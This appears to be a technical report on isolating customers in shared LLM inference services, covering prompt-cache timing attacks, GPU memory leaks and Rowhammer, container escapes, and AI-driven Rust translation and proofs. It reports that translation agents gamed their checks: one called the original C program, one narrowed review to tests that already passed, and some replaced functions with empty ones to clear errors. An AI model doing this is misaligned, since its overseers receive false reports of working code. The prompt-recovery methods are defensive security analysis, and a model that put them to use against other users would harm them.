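An attacker needs only an ordinary account to exploit cache timing. To read leftover data or flip bits, the attacker must run their own GPU kernels, so those attacks threaten companies that rent out GPUs more than companies that only serve model responses.

### How a shared cache reveals prompts

vLLM finds reusable cache blocks by their keys. If *t*ⱼ is the text in block *j* of a prompt and *H* is a hash function, which turns data into a short fingerprint, the keys are:

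k₁ = H(salt, t₁), and kⱼ = H(kⱼ₋₁, tⱼ) for every later block

The salt is optional. Without it, customers whose prompts begin with the same text get the same keys, and the engine reuses every block up to the first difference. An attacker can therefore test guesses about other customers' prompts by timing the answers.

Gu, Li and colleagues (2025) tested 17 commercial services for this effect in September and October 2024, as reported in *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs*. One account sent a prompt of 5,000 random letters. A second account then sent a prompt with the same first 95%, and the researchers compared its response time with that of a new prompt. They collected 250 timings of each kind and counted a difference only if chance would produce it less than once in 100 million tests.

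Researchers detected caching at eight providers, seven of which shared one cache among all customers. OpenAI was one of the seven, but only for an embedding model, which turns text into vectors. Its GPT-4o mini shared cached text only within an organization. At least five providers made changes after the researchers contacted them.

The audit showed that the leak existed but didn't recover anyone's prompt. In *I Know What You Asked*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) recovered prompts from a test server running SGLang, which served requests with the longest cached match first. The order of the answers showed which guess matched, so the researchers could rebuild a prompt one token at a time. They recovered all or part of the customer's input in 99% of cases when they knew the prompt's template, and succeeded in 95% with no background knowledge. With the template, they needed 60 requests to learn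 a person's gender, age, weight and height.

Despite such results, MITRE's *vLLM's Chunk-Based Prefix Caching Vulnerable to Potential Timing Side-Channel* (2025) lists a severity of only 2.6 out of 10 for vLLM's version of the leak (CVE-2025-46570), partly because the attack is assumed to be difficult.

### Does a busy server hide the leak?

*CacheSolidarity* (Pennas, Papaioannou et al., 2026) found that the timing gap between cache hits and misses grows with model size and the length of the shared text, but disappears under heavy load. Queueing delays then vary by more than the time a cache hit saves.

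Sun and Xiao (2026) found a way around this in *Where the Savings Go*. An engine works in steps, each with a limited number of tokens, and starts the next step as soon as the last one ends. If a cache hit lets a request skip 1,024 tokens of work, every request queued behind it moves forward. On an otherwise idle vLLM server, all 16 requests behind such a hit finished 68 to 69 milliseconds earlier. An attacker can therefore test a guess by timing their own requests queued behind it, ignoring the response to the guess.

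Sun and Xiao measured success as an advantage, the probability of answering "cached" when the text is in the cache minus the probability of answering "cached" when it isn't. They replayed real traffic at up to half the server's capacity and tried each guess once. For a text of 1,024 tokens, the response to the guess gave an advantage of at most 0.19, while the neighbouring requests gave at least 0.98. At three quarters of capacity, the server had sometimes already discarded the text, and the advantage from neighbouring requests ranged from 0.66 to 0.98. Load therefore hides the signal that Pennas and colleagues measured in the response to the guess, but the time saved by caching still shows in the neighbouring requests.

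This attack can confirm a guess but can't reconstruct an unknown prompt. On the busy server, Sun and Xiao tested guesses of 256 tokens or more. Even a low rate of false alarms matters if most guesses are wrong. When one guess in 1,000 is in the cache, their figures guarantee only that at least 14% of positive results are correct. The attack works better with a short list of candidates. In a test at half capacity with four possible documents, an attacker who knew when the user asked a question identified the document it had retrieved in 85% of cases. Sun and Xiao didn't test any commercial service.

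### Per-tenant salts and what they cost

A different salt for each tenant changes the first key and therefore every later one, so tenants can't reuse each other's cached blocks. vLLM's *Security* recommends a long random salt, because an attacker who guesses a tenant's salt can mount the attack again. The salt is off by default, and the operator has to choose how widely to share it. Sharing one salt across a company lets colleagues reuse each other's cached text, which per-user salts prevent.

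Providers can't always tell which requests come from different customers. A reseller may serve many customers through one account, and a provider that salts by account would treat them all as one tenant. Sun and Xiao recommend that the reseller pass the engine a separate key for each customer.

How much performance isolation loses depends on how much text tenants have in common. Pennas and colleagues cite earlier work on real prompts in which up to 30% of requests shared an opening with another user's request, and 9–60% with an earlier one from the same user. Salting per user loses only the sharing between users. Their system, CacheSolidarity, achieved up to 70% more cache reuse than isolating every user, and up to 30% lower latency. At 70%, isolation loses about 41% of the reuse CacheSolidarity achieves (1 − 1/1.7), but these are the best results of a rival design.

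Several such designs try to keep a shared cache without the leak. SafeKV uses a detector to keep sensitive text private and shares the rest. According to *From Models to Services* (2026), it handled up to 2.66 times as many requests as per-user isolation and stopped more than 94% of timing attacks, but nobody has tested the detector against attackers who adapt to it. Random delays, as proposed in *Governing the KV Cache* (2026), would leave all text shareable. Sun and Xiao assessed these approaches:

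| Defence | What an attacker can still learn |
|---|---|
| Delay hits until they look like misses | Almost everything (advantage 0.96–0.99), because other requests still finish early |
| Add random delays of about 20 ms | Almost everything for longer texts (0.99) |
| Share only text that a detector considers harmless | Whether someone sent any of the shared text |
| Stop reuse after a second customer's first hit (CacheSolidarity) | Whether that first hit occurred (0.98) |
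| Give each tenant a salt | Nothing about other tenants' cached text |

Random delays would work if they were long enough, but cutting an attacker's advantage to 0.1 on an idle server required average delays of between 0.15 and 4.9 seconds per response, which would cancel the benefit of the cache.

Sun and Xiao also prove a general bound on how much customers can gain while staying within ordinary rate limits. Let *ε* be the largest advantage that the service allows, *k* the number of other customers who sent a text, and *R* the range of the benefit, such as the longest possible response time. A customer's average gain from that text is at most *R* × *k* × *ε*. If responses take at most one second, one other customer sent the text and *ε* is 0.01, the gain is at most 10 milliseconds. If nothing leaks, the customer gains nothing, although the provider may still save energy. A provider that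 advertises faster answers from a cache shared by strangers is therefore accepting some leakage.

### Requests that get mixed up

Cache timing reveals whether someone sent a particular text, but a bookkeeping error can expose the data itself. vLLM lets a client supply an identifier for an image or recording so that the server doesn't have to hash the whole file. If two customers use the same identifier for different images, the server keeps only the image that arrived first and uses it for both. The second customer then gets an answer based on the first customer's image, and could cause this deliberately by reusing the first customer's identifier.

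vLLM leaves it to clients to choose random identifiers. A salt prevents the collision in the prefix cache, but vLLM's documentation doesn't claim the same for the two other caches that use the identifier. Leaving the identifier out is safer, because the server then hashes the file. An operator could also remove customers' identifiers before requests reach the engine.

A shared cache fails to keep customers apart when its key doesn't include the tenant. As with block ownership in the cache-block copy, memory safety doesn't cover this, but a functional proof would if its specification named an owner for every cache entry.

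### Leftover data and bit flips

When two customers' programs take turns on a GPU, one may find data that the other left behind. *LeftoverLocals* (2024) showed this for local memory, which Nvidia calls shared memory. A program that read this memory before writing to it could recover parts of another user's conversation with a language model. The flaw affected GPUs from AMD, Apple and Qualcomm, among others. Nvidia's current GPUs didn't have it, although earlier researchers had found similar leaks on Nvidia hardware.

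A memory-safe language would forbid reading uninitialized memory, which is undefined behaviour, but the attacker writes the program that does the reading and can choose any language. The driver, firmware or hardware therefore has to clear the memory between programs. An inference engine returns cache blocks to its pool without erasing them, so it has to prevent such reads within the engine itself.

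An attacker can flip bits in memory even if the software has no flaws. Memory chips store bits as electric charge in rows of cells, and very frequent access to one row can flip bits in neighbouring rows, an effect called Rowhammer. *GPUHammer* (2025) demonstrated it on Nvidia's A6000, a workstation GPU that cloud companies also rent out. The researchers flipped bits in a model's weights, which made its answers less accurate. Later attacks changed the GPU's page tables and took over the whole machine.

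Nvidia recommends turning on ECC, an error-correcting code. For every 16 bytes of data, the GPU stores one extra byte, with which it can correct one flipped bit and detect two. With three flips, it may "correct" the data to a wrong value without reporting an error. ECC was enough against the early attacks because they caused so few flips:

| Attack | GPU | Flips per gigabyte, without ECC |
|---|---|---|
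| GPUHammer (2025) | A6000 | 16 |
| GDDRHammer | A6000 | 758 |
| GPUThor (2026) | A6000 | 114,488 |
| GPUThor (2026) | A5000 | 377,552 |

In *GPUThor*, Lin, Qu and colleagues (2026) then attacked an A6000 with ECC turned on. About once an hour, they caused an error that ECC could detect but not correct. Each error makes the GPU unusable until someone resets it, which can take up to 20 minutes in a cloud. They also gained administrator rights, partly because the GPU keeps running for about 10 milliseconds after detecting such an error, which lets programs use the corrupted data.

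ECC is still worth turning on, since it corrects single flips and makes the attack much slower, but it can't be the only protection on these cards. The results cover four workstation GPUs with GDDR6 memory. Nvidia's large data-centre GPUs, such as the H100 and B200, use HBM instead, so the flip rates don't apply to them. Renting each GPU to one customer at a time protects other customers' data on that card, but an attacker could still try to take over the host through the GPU.

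### Escapes from containers

Many GPU clouds run each customer's software in a container, a group of processes with a restricted view of the machine. Containers share the host's operating-system kernel, and the Nvidia Container Toolkit gives them access to the GPU. Part of the toolkit runs with high privileges while a container starts, and the customer may already control the container's files at that point.

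Wiz reported two flaws in this step. In CVE-2024-0132, the toolkit checked a file location and used it a moment later, and a malicious container image could change the location's contents between the check and the use. This could expose the host's files, including other customers' files. In CVE-2025-23266, a privileged start-up program accepted settings from the image that could make it load the attacker's code. Nvidia fixed both flaws in newer versions of the toolkit.

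Neither flaw is a memory error, so rewriting the toolkit in Rust wouldn't have removed them. An operator can limit the damage from the next flaw by giving each customer's containers their own virtual machine. An attacker who escapes a container then reaches only that customer's virtual machine and still has to get past the hypervisor.

### Comparing the remedies

| Remedy | What it protects against | What it leaves open | Main cost |
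|---|---|---|---|
| One customer per GPU | Cache timing, and leaks between programs on the GPU | Escapes to a shared host | Idle capacity and no shared batches |
| A partitioned GPU | Most direct sharing of GPU memory | Flaws in the common driver and firmware | A copy of the weights in each partition |
| One virtual machine per customer | Container escapes | Hypervisor flaws | Less flexible use of the host |
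| Confidential virtual machine | A host or hypervisor that tries to read data | Flaws and leaks inside the virtual machine | From 1% to about 40% in speed |

Nvidia's Multi-Instance GPU feature can divide a data-centre GPU into as many as seven hardware partitions, each with its own processing cores and share of memory. This suits small models best. A seventh of a B200's 183 GB of usable memory is about 26 GB, which would just hold the weights of a 13-billion-parameter model at two bytes per parameter, with no room for a KV cache.

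A virtual machine with its own GPU is a stronger boundary, but it depends on the hypervisor assigning the GPU to the right customer, which Amazon's proofs for its Nitro Isolation Engine don't yet cover. None of the remedies separates customers who send prompts to the same inference engine, so an operator who wants to keep customers apart has to run a separate engine for each one, or at least for those who pay for isolation.

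Confidential computing hides a virtual machine's memory from the cloud operator and encrypts traffic between the virtual machine and the GPU. The hardware signs a report, called an attestation, of the software that the virtual machine loaded.

Measurements of the slowdown differ widely. Wang, Waqas and Smith (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX*, tested two models on one GPU. The first token took 22% longer to arrive with the smaller model and 28% longer with the larger one. Throughput fell by 15.0% and 17.5% compared with normal operation. They report these gaps as 17.7% and 21.1% because they divide by the lower, confidential figure.

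Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, found that confidential computing reduced performance by only 1–3% on well-configured B200 servers, but by 30–40% with standard software. Both work for Confidential.ai, which has an interest in low figures, but they also explain the slowdown. Launching a GPU kernel took 15.7 microseconds instead of 3.45 because the driver encrypts its commands to the GPU's management processor. A test program that launched about 181 GPU kernels per step took 2.41 times as long with confidential computing, but only 1.04 times as long when it recorded all the launches in advance and sent them as a single command. Encrypting traffic between GPUs still adds overhead of about 1.5% with four GPUs and 3% with eight.

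Wang and colleagues didn't profile the slowdown they measured, so it isn't clear how much of it better software would remove. Both papers tested speed but assumed the security rather than testing it.

Two attacks from 2025 showed that people with physical access to a server can get around confidential computing, although Asad and Grunseid include such people among those it keeps out. TEE.fail used a device between a server's processor and its DDR5 memory to record encrypted traffic and extract the keys that sign attestations. An operator with such keys could pass off an unprotected machine, including its GPU, as a protected one. Battering RAM used a similar device on older DDR4 servers. Both attacks require someone to open the server, so confidential computing still helps against remote intruders and curious administrators, but less against a data-centre owner determined to cheat.

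### What a noninterference proof would have to cover

A noninterference proof for tenants A and B has to start with a list of what B observes. For all of B's later requests, Sun and Xiao include the content and arrival time of every token, usage figures, bills and rejections. The proof would then have to cover everything that could carry A's secrets into those observations: the engine's cache and scheduler, the GPU kernels, the driver, the firmware and the hypervisor. It would also have to assume that memory doesn't flip bits.

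Even the content of B's answers can depend on who else is in the batch. GPU kernels may add numbers in a different order when the batch size changes, and rounding can make the result depend on that order. With the 32-bit rounding described earlier, adding 1 to 16,777,216 twice leaves it unchanged, but adding 2 at once gives 16,777,218. Tiny differences can occasionally change which token the model chooses. Kernels that always add in the same order avoid the problem, but Sun and Xiao note that vLLM 0.26 doesn't provide them throughout.

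Timing is harder to include in a proof because most formal models describe what a program computes, not how long it takes. The proofs for seL4 and Atmosphere leave it out for this reason. Durations also depend on the physical state of the chip. Sun and Xiao held the results of each step until a fixed deadline, with a 2% margin, but an attacker still had an advantage of 0.55 because the GPU ran faster after the short idle period that a cache hit created.

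They do prove that, under strict assumptions, a shared cache could hide hits completely on a single server. The engine would skip the cached work but hold each answer until a simulated server without shared hits would have released it. Since nobody knows exactly how long the skipped work would have taken, the engine must add a small pause to every step that might contain a hit. They estimate that on a fully loaded server, these pauses would use up the time saved by one 1,024-token hit within 0.4 to 50 seconds, and the total delay would keep growing after that.

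A more practical goal is to prove that two tenants never use the same cache block unless they have the same salt. This is an ordinary functional property of the cache manager, and a tool like Verus could prove it under the assumption that different texts never produce the same key. The property removes the timing signal from shared text, and proving it doesn't require a model of time. Tenants could still notice each other's load, since a busy server answers everyone more slowly.

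## How has AI changed the cost of rewriting and proving code?

Language models have made it cheap to translate a program into Rust. Two projects from 2026 paid between 6 and 31 cents in model fees per line of the original program, and each translation took less than two weeks. Checking a translation is now more work than producing it, because the new program can pass every available test and still behave differently from the original. Machine-written proofs are safer to accept than machine-written translations because a proof checker rejects wrong proofs, but somebody still has to decide what to prove.

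### The translation loop

Systems that translate with language models mostly repeat the same steps:

1. Split the program into pieces that the model can handle.
2. Have the model write each piece in Rust.
3. Compile the result and give the compiler's error messages back to the model.
4. Run the tests.
5. Give the failures back to the model, and repeat until everything passes.

Producing Rust full of unsafe blocks is much easier than producing safe Rust. C2Rust, an older tool that uses fixed rules instead of a model, turns each C pointer into a raw pointer. *Mostly Automatic Translation of Language Interpreters from C to Safe Rust* (Wang, Paulsen and colleagues, 2026) tested it on an awk interpreter. The 6,332 lines of C became 28,215 lines of Rust with 2,327 raw pointer declarations. This version passed all 279 tests, but Rust's compiler doesn't check raw pointers, so a memory error in the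 C would probably survive the translation.

To produce safe Rust, the translator has to work out facts that C code doesn't state, such as which part of the program owns a buffer and whether two pointers can refer to the same memory. In the C++ cache-block copy, for example, `src` and `dst` can point into the same KV-cache pool. Safe Rust doesn't allow a writable reference to the pool while a read-only one is in use. The translator would have to split the pool in two at the right place or pass positions instead of references, and change every caller to match.

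DARPA, the US defence research agency, funds a programme called TRACTOR (Translating All C to Rust). According to *The Great Refactor* (2025), a proposal from the US think tank IFP, the programme covers both AI and older methods. It starts from C, whereas PyTorch's core is written in C++.

### Six interpreters in safe Rust

Wang and colleagues built Reboot, a system that translates interpreters (programs that run other programs). Reboot splits a program by feature. Earlier systems usually split it by function, which made testing hard because a single translated function can't run by itself. For mujs, a JavaScript interpreter, Reboot first removed features from the C program step by step until it could only print text. It then translated this small version and restored the features one at a time, testing a complete interpreter at each step.

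Several copies of Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model from 2025, shared the work. One translated the code, another ran the tests and looked for cheating, a third reviewed the translation and rejected unsafe blocks, and a manager decided what to do next. When they got stuck, a researcher answered a question or corrected the instructions, which took about five minutes each time.

| Interpreter | Lines of C | Model fees | Fees per line | Human interventions | Hidden tests passed |
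|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| awk | 6,332 | $714 | 11 cents | 1 | 79% |
| gnu-bc | 7,525 | $463 | 6 cents | 1 | 79% |
| wren | 8,325 | $950 | 11 cents | 8 | 92% |
| picoc | 8,486 | $971 | 11 cents | 4 | 70% |
| mujs | 17,090 | $958 | 6 cents | 4 | 75% |
| pocketpy | 23,271 | $1,782 | 8 cents | 11 | 62% |

Each translation took between 28 and 90 hours and passed all the tests that Reboot had been given. The scores in the last column are lower because they come from 126 to 218 further tests per program, which the researchers wrote and withheld from Reboot. The correct answers came from the C version, so the score shows how closely the translation matches the original in behavior the given tests didn't cover. A failure on these further tests usually isn't a security hole, but it can break a program that relies on the interpreter.

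The mujs results show that a translation can pass all the tests it was given and still fail many others. Reboot's translation passed all 187 given tests, but only 84% of the 9,853 tests that the C version passes in an official JavaScript test suite. When the same agents translated mujs without removing features first, the result also passed all 187 given tests, but only 36% of the official ones.

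Some agents also cheated. In a trial without feature removal, the translating agent for pocketpy produced a program that called the original C version. In a second attempt, the manager told the reviewers to check only the tests that already passed. A team that uses such a system needs some checks that the agents cannot see or change. A researcher spent 10 to 20 hours per program writing the hidden tests, while the interventions took less than an hour even for pocketpy.

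The security results are better. Wang and colleagues put 20 old vulnerabilities back into mujs, translated it, and ran the original attacks on the result. By their assessment, the translation eliminated 14 of the flaws and reduced four to milder failures, such as crashes without memory corruption. The other two let an attacker exhaust the stack through endless recursion, which safe Rust doesn't prevent. The translations were slower than the C programs, and in five of the six, the median test took 1.28 to 1.51 times as long. The researchers hadn't tried to optimize them, and they ran each translation only once, so another run could come out better or worse.

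### Bun's port from Zig

Bun is a program for running JavaScript outside a browser. Jarred Sumner originally wrote it in Zig, a low-level language that, like C, leaves memory management to the programmer. Anthropic bought Bun in December 2025 and uses it in its coding tool, Claude Code. In May 2026 Sumner used an unreleased Anthropic model, Claude Fable 5, to port all 535,496 lines of Zig to Rust in 11 days. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) puts the model fees at about $165,000 at list prices, or 31 cents per line. Sumner estimates that three engineers who knew the code would have needed a year. His employer sells the model and benefits from a favourable account, but the code is public.

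An 11-day rewrite is also less likely to overrun, because the old program hardly changes in that time. The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Pulse* explains that conventional rewrites overrun because the old program keeps gaining features that the new one then needs as well. An estimate of nine months can turn into more than two years.

Unlike Reboot, Sumner translated the code as literally as possible, file by file, and left the clean-up for later. The model first wrote a guide to matching Zig patterns with Rust ones and a table of how long each stored reference had to stay valid. Up to 64 copies of Claude then worked in parallel. Two reviewers checked each change without seeing the author's reasoning, and had instructions to assume the code was wrong. At one stage the code had about 16,000 compiler errors, and some agents removed errors by replacing functions with empty ones until Sumner changed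 the instructions. Bun's tests are in TypeScript, so they could run against both the Zig and Rust versions. On Linux they make almost 1.4 million individual checks.

### Unsafe code and defects in the port

A literal translation keeps many of the original's pointers. In July 2026 the Bun port had about 13,000 `unsafe` keywords, and roughly 4% of its code was inside unsafe blocks. Android's Rust has a similar share, but the share is a poor measure of whether the surrounding safe functions prevent misuse. Some of Bun's safe functions didn't prevent it. abhay-byte's *Bun Rust Rewrite* (2026) summarizes a report that safe code could call a function in the port and get a reference to memory that was no longer valid. The proposed fix was to mark that function as unsafe, which warns programmers but doesn't make it safe.

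Bun's *Rust codebase audit* (2026), which an AI generated a week after the port was complete, counted 13,365 unsafe blocks. It estimated that about 9,300 could become safe code and about 4,000 would have to stay unsafe. The first step it proposed was to fix the faulty safe functions. The project now runs a growing part of its code under Miri, an interpreter that detects undefined behaviour. But Miri checks only the executions it is given and, according to its Rust documentation, can't establish that code is free of undefined behaviour.

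By July, Sumner knew of 19 bugs that the port had introduced, and the team had fixed them all. Most came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. In one case, the code that updated a table was inside an assertion, a check meant to catch programming mistakes. Zig ran that code in every build, but Rust leaves debug assertions out of release builds, so those builds didn't update the table.

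Another fault shows how Rust can help even in a literal port. The Zig code contained an indexing error that could write one element past the end of an array. Bun's macOS and Linux builds had bounds checks turned off, so nothing would have stopped the write. The Rust version kept the error but panicked instead of corrupting memory.

The port also fixed old bugs. Bun's plan for the rewrite, quoted in *TWiR quote of the week*, cites 75 past bugs that wouldn't have compiled in a language with Rust's ownership rules and automatic clean-up. Sumner lists 128 bugs in the last Zig version that are fixed in the new one, though some fixes came from work after the port.

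Techzine's *Bun zet verrassende stap van Zig naar Rust* reports complaints that developers altered some tests so that the Rust version would pass. Sumner says that nobody skipped or deleted any tests, but that doesn't rule out alterations. Some alterations would be harmless. For example, one test expected a deeply nested file to cause an error, but the Rust version used less stack space and read the file successfully.

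The 11 days also leave out most of the checking. The first stable release with the Rust code came out on 20 August, 14 weeks after Sumner merged the port (Jarred, Ciro and colleagues, *Bun 1.4*, 2026). Piirainen's *Bun 1.4 Rust rewrite is not looking good* lists the release dates that Bun announced and missed, starting with 7 July. Between the merge and the release, the team completed 11 rounds of AI security review and started continuous fuzzing of its parsers. The $165,000 covers none of this work. Some people were already using the port by July, however, when Willison (2026) found the names of Bun's Rust source files inside Claude Code.

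Bun's developers have since used a better test for translated code. They ported Microsoft's TypeScript type checker, and their version passes all 51,210 checks in the official suite. In *Bun v1.4.3*, Sumner (2026) says that passing the suite wasn't enough for such a complex program, so the team also deliberately misconfigured 72 open-source projects and compared the two checkers' error messages. Developers can test any translation this way, because the original program gives the expected output for any input.

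### What the Great Refactor would buy

IFP proposes spending $100 million, or $1 per line, to translate 100 million lines of important open-source code into Rust before 2030. At the prices Reboot and Bun paid, model fees would be 8 to 31 cents per line, so the budget isn't obviously too low.

Checking the code is the harder problem. IFP says human review is already the main bottleneck, and plans for a team of tens of people. If 50 people worked for five years, each would have to review 400,000 lines a year, or about 1,800 every working day. Nobody can review code carefully at that speed, so most of the checking would have to be automatic. IFP plans for this, and would favour libraries that already have good tests.

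IFP also expects savings of about $2 billion. It assumes that a flaw costs $3,000 to fix, that attackers exploit 0.5% of flaws, and that each exploited flaw costs $4.8 million. The expected cost per flaw is then:

$3,000 + 0.005 × $4,800,000 = $27,000

To save $2 billion, the project would have to remove about 74,000 memory-safety flaws, or 740 per million lines. Google's historical rate for C and C++ is higher, but it doesn't fit Android's yearly counts, and old code tends to have fewer flaws left. IFP would choose libraries with a bad record, which would raise the number of flaws removed, but $2 billion still looks optimistic. The project would recover its $100 million cost by removing about 3,700 flaws.

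Those savings would also depend on people installing the new libraries. IFP acknowledges that organizations are often slow to update and that many maintainers don't know Rust well enough to take over a translation.

### Why a tensor runtime is harder to translate

Neither Reboot nor Bun's port translated a program that resembles the core of an inference engine. Reboot's six interpreters are standalone C programs, chosen partly because they have no complex dependencies. Bun's port did not translate its C++ code, which is about 20% of the total, or large C and C++ libraries such as its JavaScript engine. PyTorch's core is also C++, and it calls closed-source CUDA libraries that an outside team can't translate.

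A translated tensor runtime would also be harder to compare with the original than a translated interpreter, whose output either matches or doesn't. A tensor runtime's results can vary slightly with the order of additions, so the tests have to tolerate small differences, which could hide some real errors. Translating CUDA kernels raises the same problem, and a test can also miss a data race that happens only occasionally.

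### Why a machine-written proof can be safe to accept

A model can write proofs in a similar loop, with a proof checker in place of the tests. Isabelle checks every step of a proof the same way, whether a person or a model suggested it. If the model writes a wrong proof, the team loses some computing time but doesn't trust a false result.

AI should help most with invariants, which accounted for 80% of the work of linking seL4's two specifications. People who rely on the finished proof don't need to judge whether its invariants were well chosen, so a model can try many and the checker will reject any that don't hold. The same applies to loop invariants and hints in Verus, although a Verus result also depends on a solver, which is a large and complicated program.

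People still have to read the specification. If the contract for the cache-block copy required only that the buffer's length stay the same, a function that copied nothing would satisfy it. If the contract left out the ownership condition, a proof could succeed for code that writes into another tenant's block. A checker can't detect either mistake, because the specification is its only record of what the programmer wanted.

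A model that is allowed to edit the specification could also weaken it until the proof succeeds, or add contradictory assumptions, which make anything provable. Isabelle, Lean and Verus also have commands for leaving a step unproved while work continues. After what Reboot's agents did to their tests, a team should expect such shortcuts. It should settle the specification first, prevent the model from changing it, and reject any proof that uses these commands or adds assumptions.

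LARK, the Lean-based checker for GPU kernels, shows that it is possible to prove properties of GPU code, although its proofs don't cover numerical accuracy. Models can also help with specifications. An AI assistant did so with the Kani contracts for Hifitime, which worked because the contracts came from documentation independent of the code. If a model derives a contract from the code itself, it may copy any bugs in the code into the contract.

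A rough calculation suggests that model fees wouldn't be the main obstacle to a large proof. seL4's specifications and original proof took 11.5 person-years, or about $1.6 million at the labour rate behind the $362-per-line estimate. The proof had about 200,000 lines, so it cost about $8 per line. Reboot's model fees averaged 8 cents per line of C. A model could therefore use about 100 times as much computing per line of proof as Reboot used per line of C before its fees matched seL4's labour cost per line. The calculation doesn't show that a model could complete such a proof, and people would still have to write or check the specification.

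Repairing existing proofs may be a better first use of AI than writing new ones. When seL4's developers added single-use reply tokens, repairing the proofs took about a person-year. After a change like this, much of the specification stays the same, and the model can use the old proof as an example. If repairs took less work, it would also be more practical to verify code that changes often.

### When flaws become easier to find

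AI also helps both attackers and defenders find flaws faster. As described earlier, Anthropic's model found an out-of-bounds write in a virtual machine monitor written in a memory-safe language. Phoronix's *Rustls 0.23.46 Released With Four Security Fixes* reports that OpenAI found 13 of the bugs fixed in one release of rustls, a Rust library for encrypted connections. Two of those 13 were among the four security flaws that the release fixed.

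None of those four flaws is a memory-safety violation. One of them could write secret keys to log files, and another let a stranger make the program reserve up to a gigabyte of memory, though only with an optional feature turned on. AI tools will probably keep finding flaws of this kind after a team moves to Rust.

Faster discovery makes it more valuable to remove a whole class of flaws. A team that fixes flaws one by one has to find each one before an attacker does, then get customers to install the fix. If attackers exploited 2% of flaws instead of the 0.5% IFP assumes, the expected cost per flaw would rise from $27,000 to $99,000. The Great Refactor would then pay for itself by removing fewer than 1,100 flaws. Defenders can use the same tools to find flaws in their existing C++, which leaves fewer for a rewrite to remove, but they can't know how many they have missed.

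## Which path buys the most assurance per engineering dollar?

Compiler hardening is the cheapest useful protection for existing C++. The small layer that isolates customers from one another is the best place to spend money on Rust, and then on formal proof. Fully proving a large C++ runtime is poor value under almost any assumptions. The ranking of the options in between depends on figures that nobody has measured, so a team has to use its own estimates and see whether the ranking changes.

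### What would have to be measured

For one layer of the serving stack and one protection, a reasonable measure is:

assurance per dollar = (*F* × *s* × *w*) / (*B* + *M*)

*F* is the number of serious flaws that would be discovered without the protection over some period, such as five years. *s* is the share the protection removes, and *w* weights each flaw by what it exposes. *B* is the cost of building the protection, and *M* is the cost of maintaining it, including slower releases and extra computing.

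The White House's Office of the National Cyber Director (ONCD) explained in *Back to the Building Blocks* (2024) why *F* is hard to estimate. Counts of known vulnerabilities don't predict future ones, programs lack the uniform structure a general measure would need, and large systems don't fit the usual statistical models.

Better data on *s* is scarce because researchers usually test each protection alone against one class of flaw. Laramore, Spracklen and Jadliwala (2026), in *Beyond Single-Vulnerability Evaluation*, call the result an "engineering decision gap". A team can't tell from such tests whether adding several protections to its C code would cost less than moving to Rust. In their own experiments, they compare speed and coverage but not labour cost.

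The weight *w* depends on whose losses count. In *It Is Time to Standardize Principles and Practices for Software Memory Safety* (Communications of the ACM, February 2025), twenty-one researchers and engineers argued that vendors pay for memory safety but bear few of the costs of going without it. A company that counts only its own losses will therefore choose a smaller weight than its customers would.

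Directly measuring the whole ratio of assurance to engineering cost would require two similar teams to maintain the same runtime for years with different protections, and no company has much reason to pay for that.

### What governments and researchers recommend

ONCD called the choice of programming language the "highest leverage method" for reducing memory-safety flaws, and treated memory-safe hardware and formal proof as complements. Its main exception was space systems, which need low-level control and predictable timing and can't use a garbage collector. Rust meets those conditions, but ONCD considered it not yet proven in space. For existing code, ONCD suggested rewriting the riskiest functions or libraries first.

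This ranking is based on the share of flaws that memory errors cause and on results from large migrations such as Android's. The ONCD report gives no cost figures and says that good security metrics don't exist yet. The evidence strongly supports writing new code in a safe language, but it is weaker evidence that rewriting old code is the best use of money.

The June 2025 joint guidance from the US National Security Agency (NSA) and CISA is more cautious. As NSA (2025) summarizes it, organizations should consider whether a memory-safe language is practical for them, and they don't have to rewrite all their existing code. Infosecurity Magazine's *NSA and CISA Urge Adoption of Memory Safe Languages for Safety* lists the obstacles the agencies acknowledge: tightly coupled components, overhead when languages call each other, immature tools, and libraries that exist only in unsafe languages. PyTorch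 and CUDA present most of these obstacles. Where switching languages isn't feasible, the agencies suggest memory tagging or compiler hardening.

The Communications of the ACM article proposes a standard with graded levels of assurance instead of recommending a single technology. A buyer could ask for "strong memory safety" and accept either Rust or C++ on CHERI. The article distinguishes protections that always stop a given error from those, such as memory tagging, that depend on chance or secrets. One of its sample policies would give data centres 15 years to bring strong memory safety to the software that isolates government systems from other customers. At least one author, Robert Watson, works on CHERI, which would benefit from a standard that doesn't favour languages over hardware. The Open Source Security Foundation has since published its own graded framework, introduced in *Announcing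 the Release of “The Memory Safety Continuum”*.

Even seL4's developers, the Trustworthy Systems research group, say that full proof doesn't suit "casual software development". They compare its cost with that of certification to level 6 of the Common Criteria, an international security standard. An industry rule of thumb for that level is $1,000 per line, or by their estimate about $8.7 million for a kernel of seL4's size. On microkerneldude, Heiser cites a similar figure from Green Hills, which sells a high-assurance microkernel. A proof at $400 a line saves money for a buyer who would otherwise pay for certification, but an AI company that doesn't need a certificate has to compare the proof with cheaper alternatives.

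### What the sceptics say

According to *US Pushes Software Developers to Embrace Memory Safe Languages* (Fozi, 2025), Google has said that rewriting all of its C++ would probably be "impractical". *CHERI under Fault Injection* (2026) describes Rust as an incomplete short-term solution for large, mature codebases because they are expensive to rewrite. *Documentation-Guided Agentic Codebase Migration from C to Rust* (2026) says manual porting is too expensive for many organizations and proposes automating it. These objections apply mainly to rewriting everything by hand and are weaker against machine translation of one library.

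Laramore and colleagues are sceptical of hardening C. They combined Checked C, which adds bounds checks, with allocators that prevent attacks on freed memory. The combination covered five of six classes of memory error, and those five account for 99.8% of the recorded vulnerabilities they considered. But Rust was faster in seven of nine benchmarks, and the hardened C programs took up to 4.5 times as long. Another combination, Checked C with a memory-tagging tool, crashed immediately.

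Google's average slowdown of 0.30% is consistent with this, because its library checks cover much less. Hardening adds little overhead as long as a team accepts partial coverage. If the team also wants to prevent ordinary C code from using freed memory, Rust may be faster.

### A worked example

Suppose an AI company has a 500,000-line C++ runtime, 50,000 lines of CUDA, and a 10,000-line C++ isolation layer that controls which memory each customer can reach. At $400 a line, a full proof would cost $200 million for the runtime, $20 million for the CUDA code, and $4 million for the isolation layer. Heiser says experience suggests that effort grows with the square of code size. If so, the runtime would take 2,500 times as much effort as the isolation layer and cost $10 billion.

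The inputs below are assumptions for a five-year period, and a team should replace them with its own:

- The C++ has 200 serious flaws per million lines, which means 100 in the runtime and two in the isolation layer.
- Memory errors make up 70% of these flaws.
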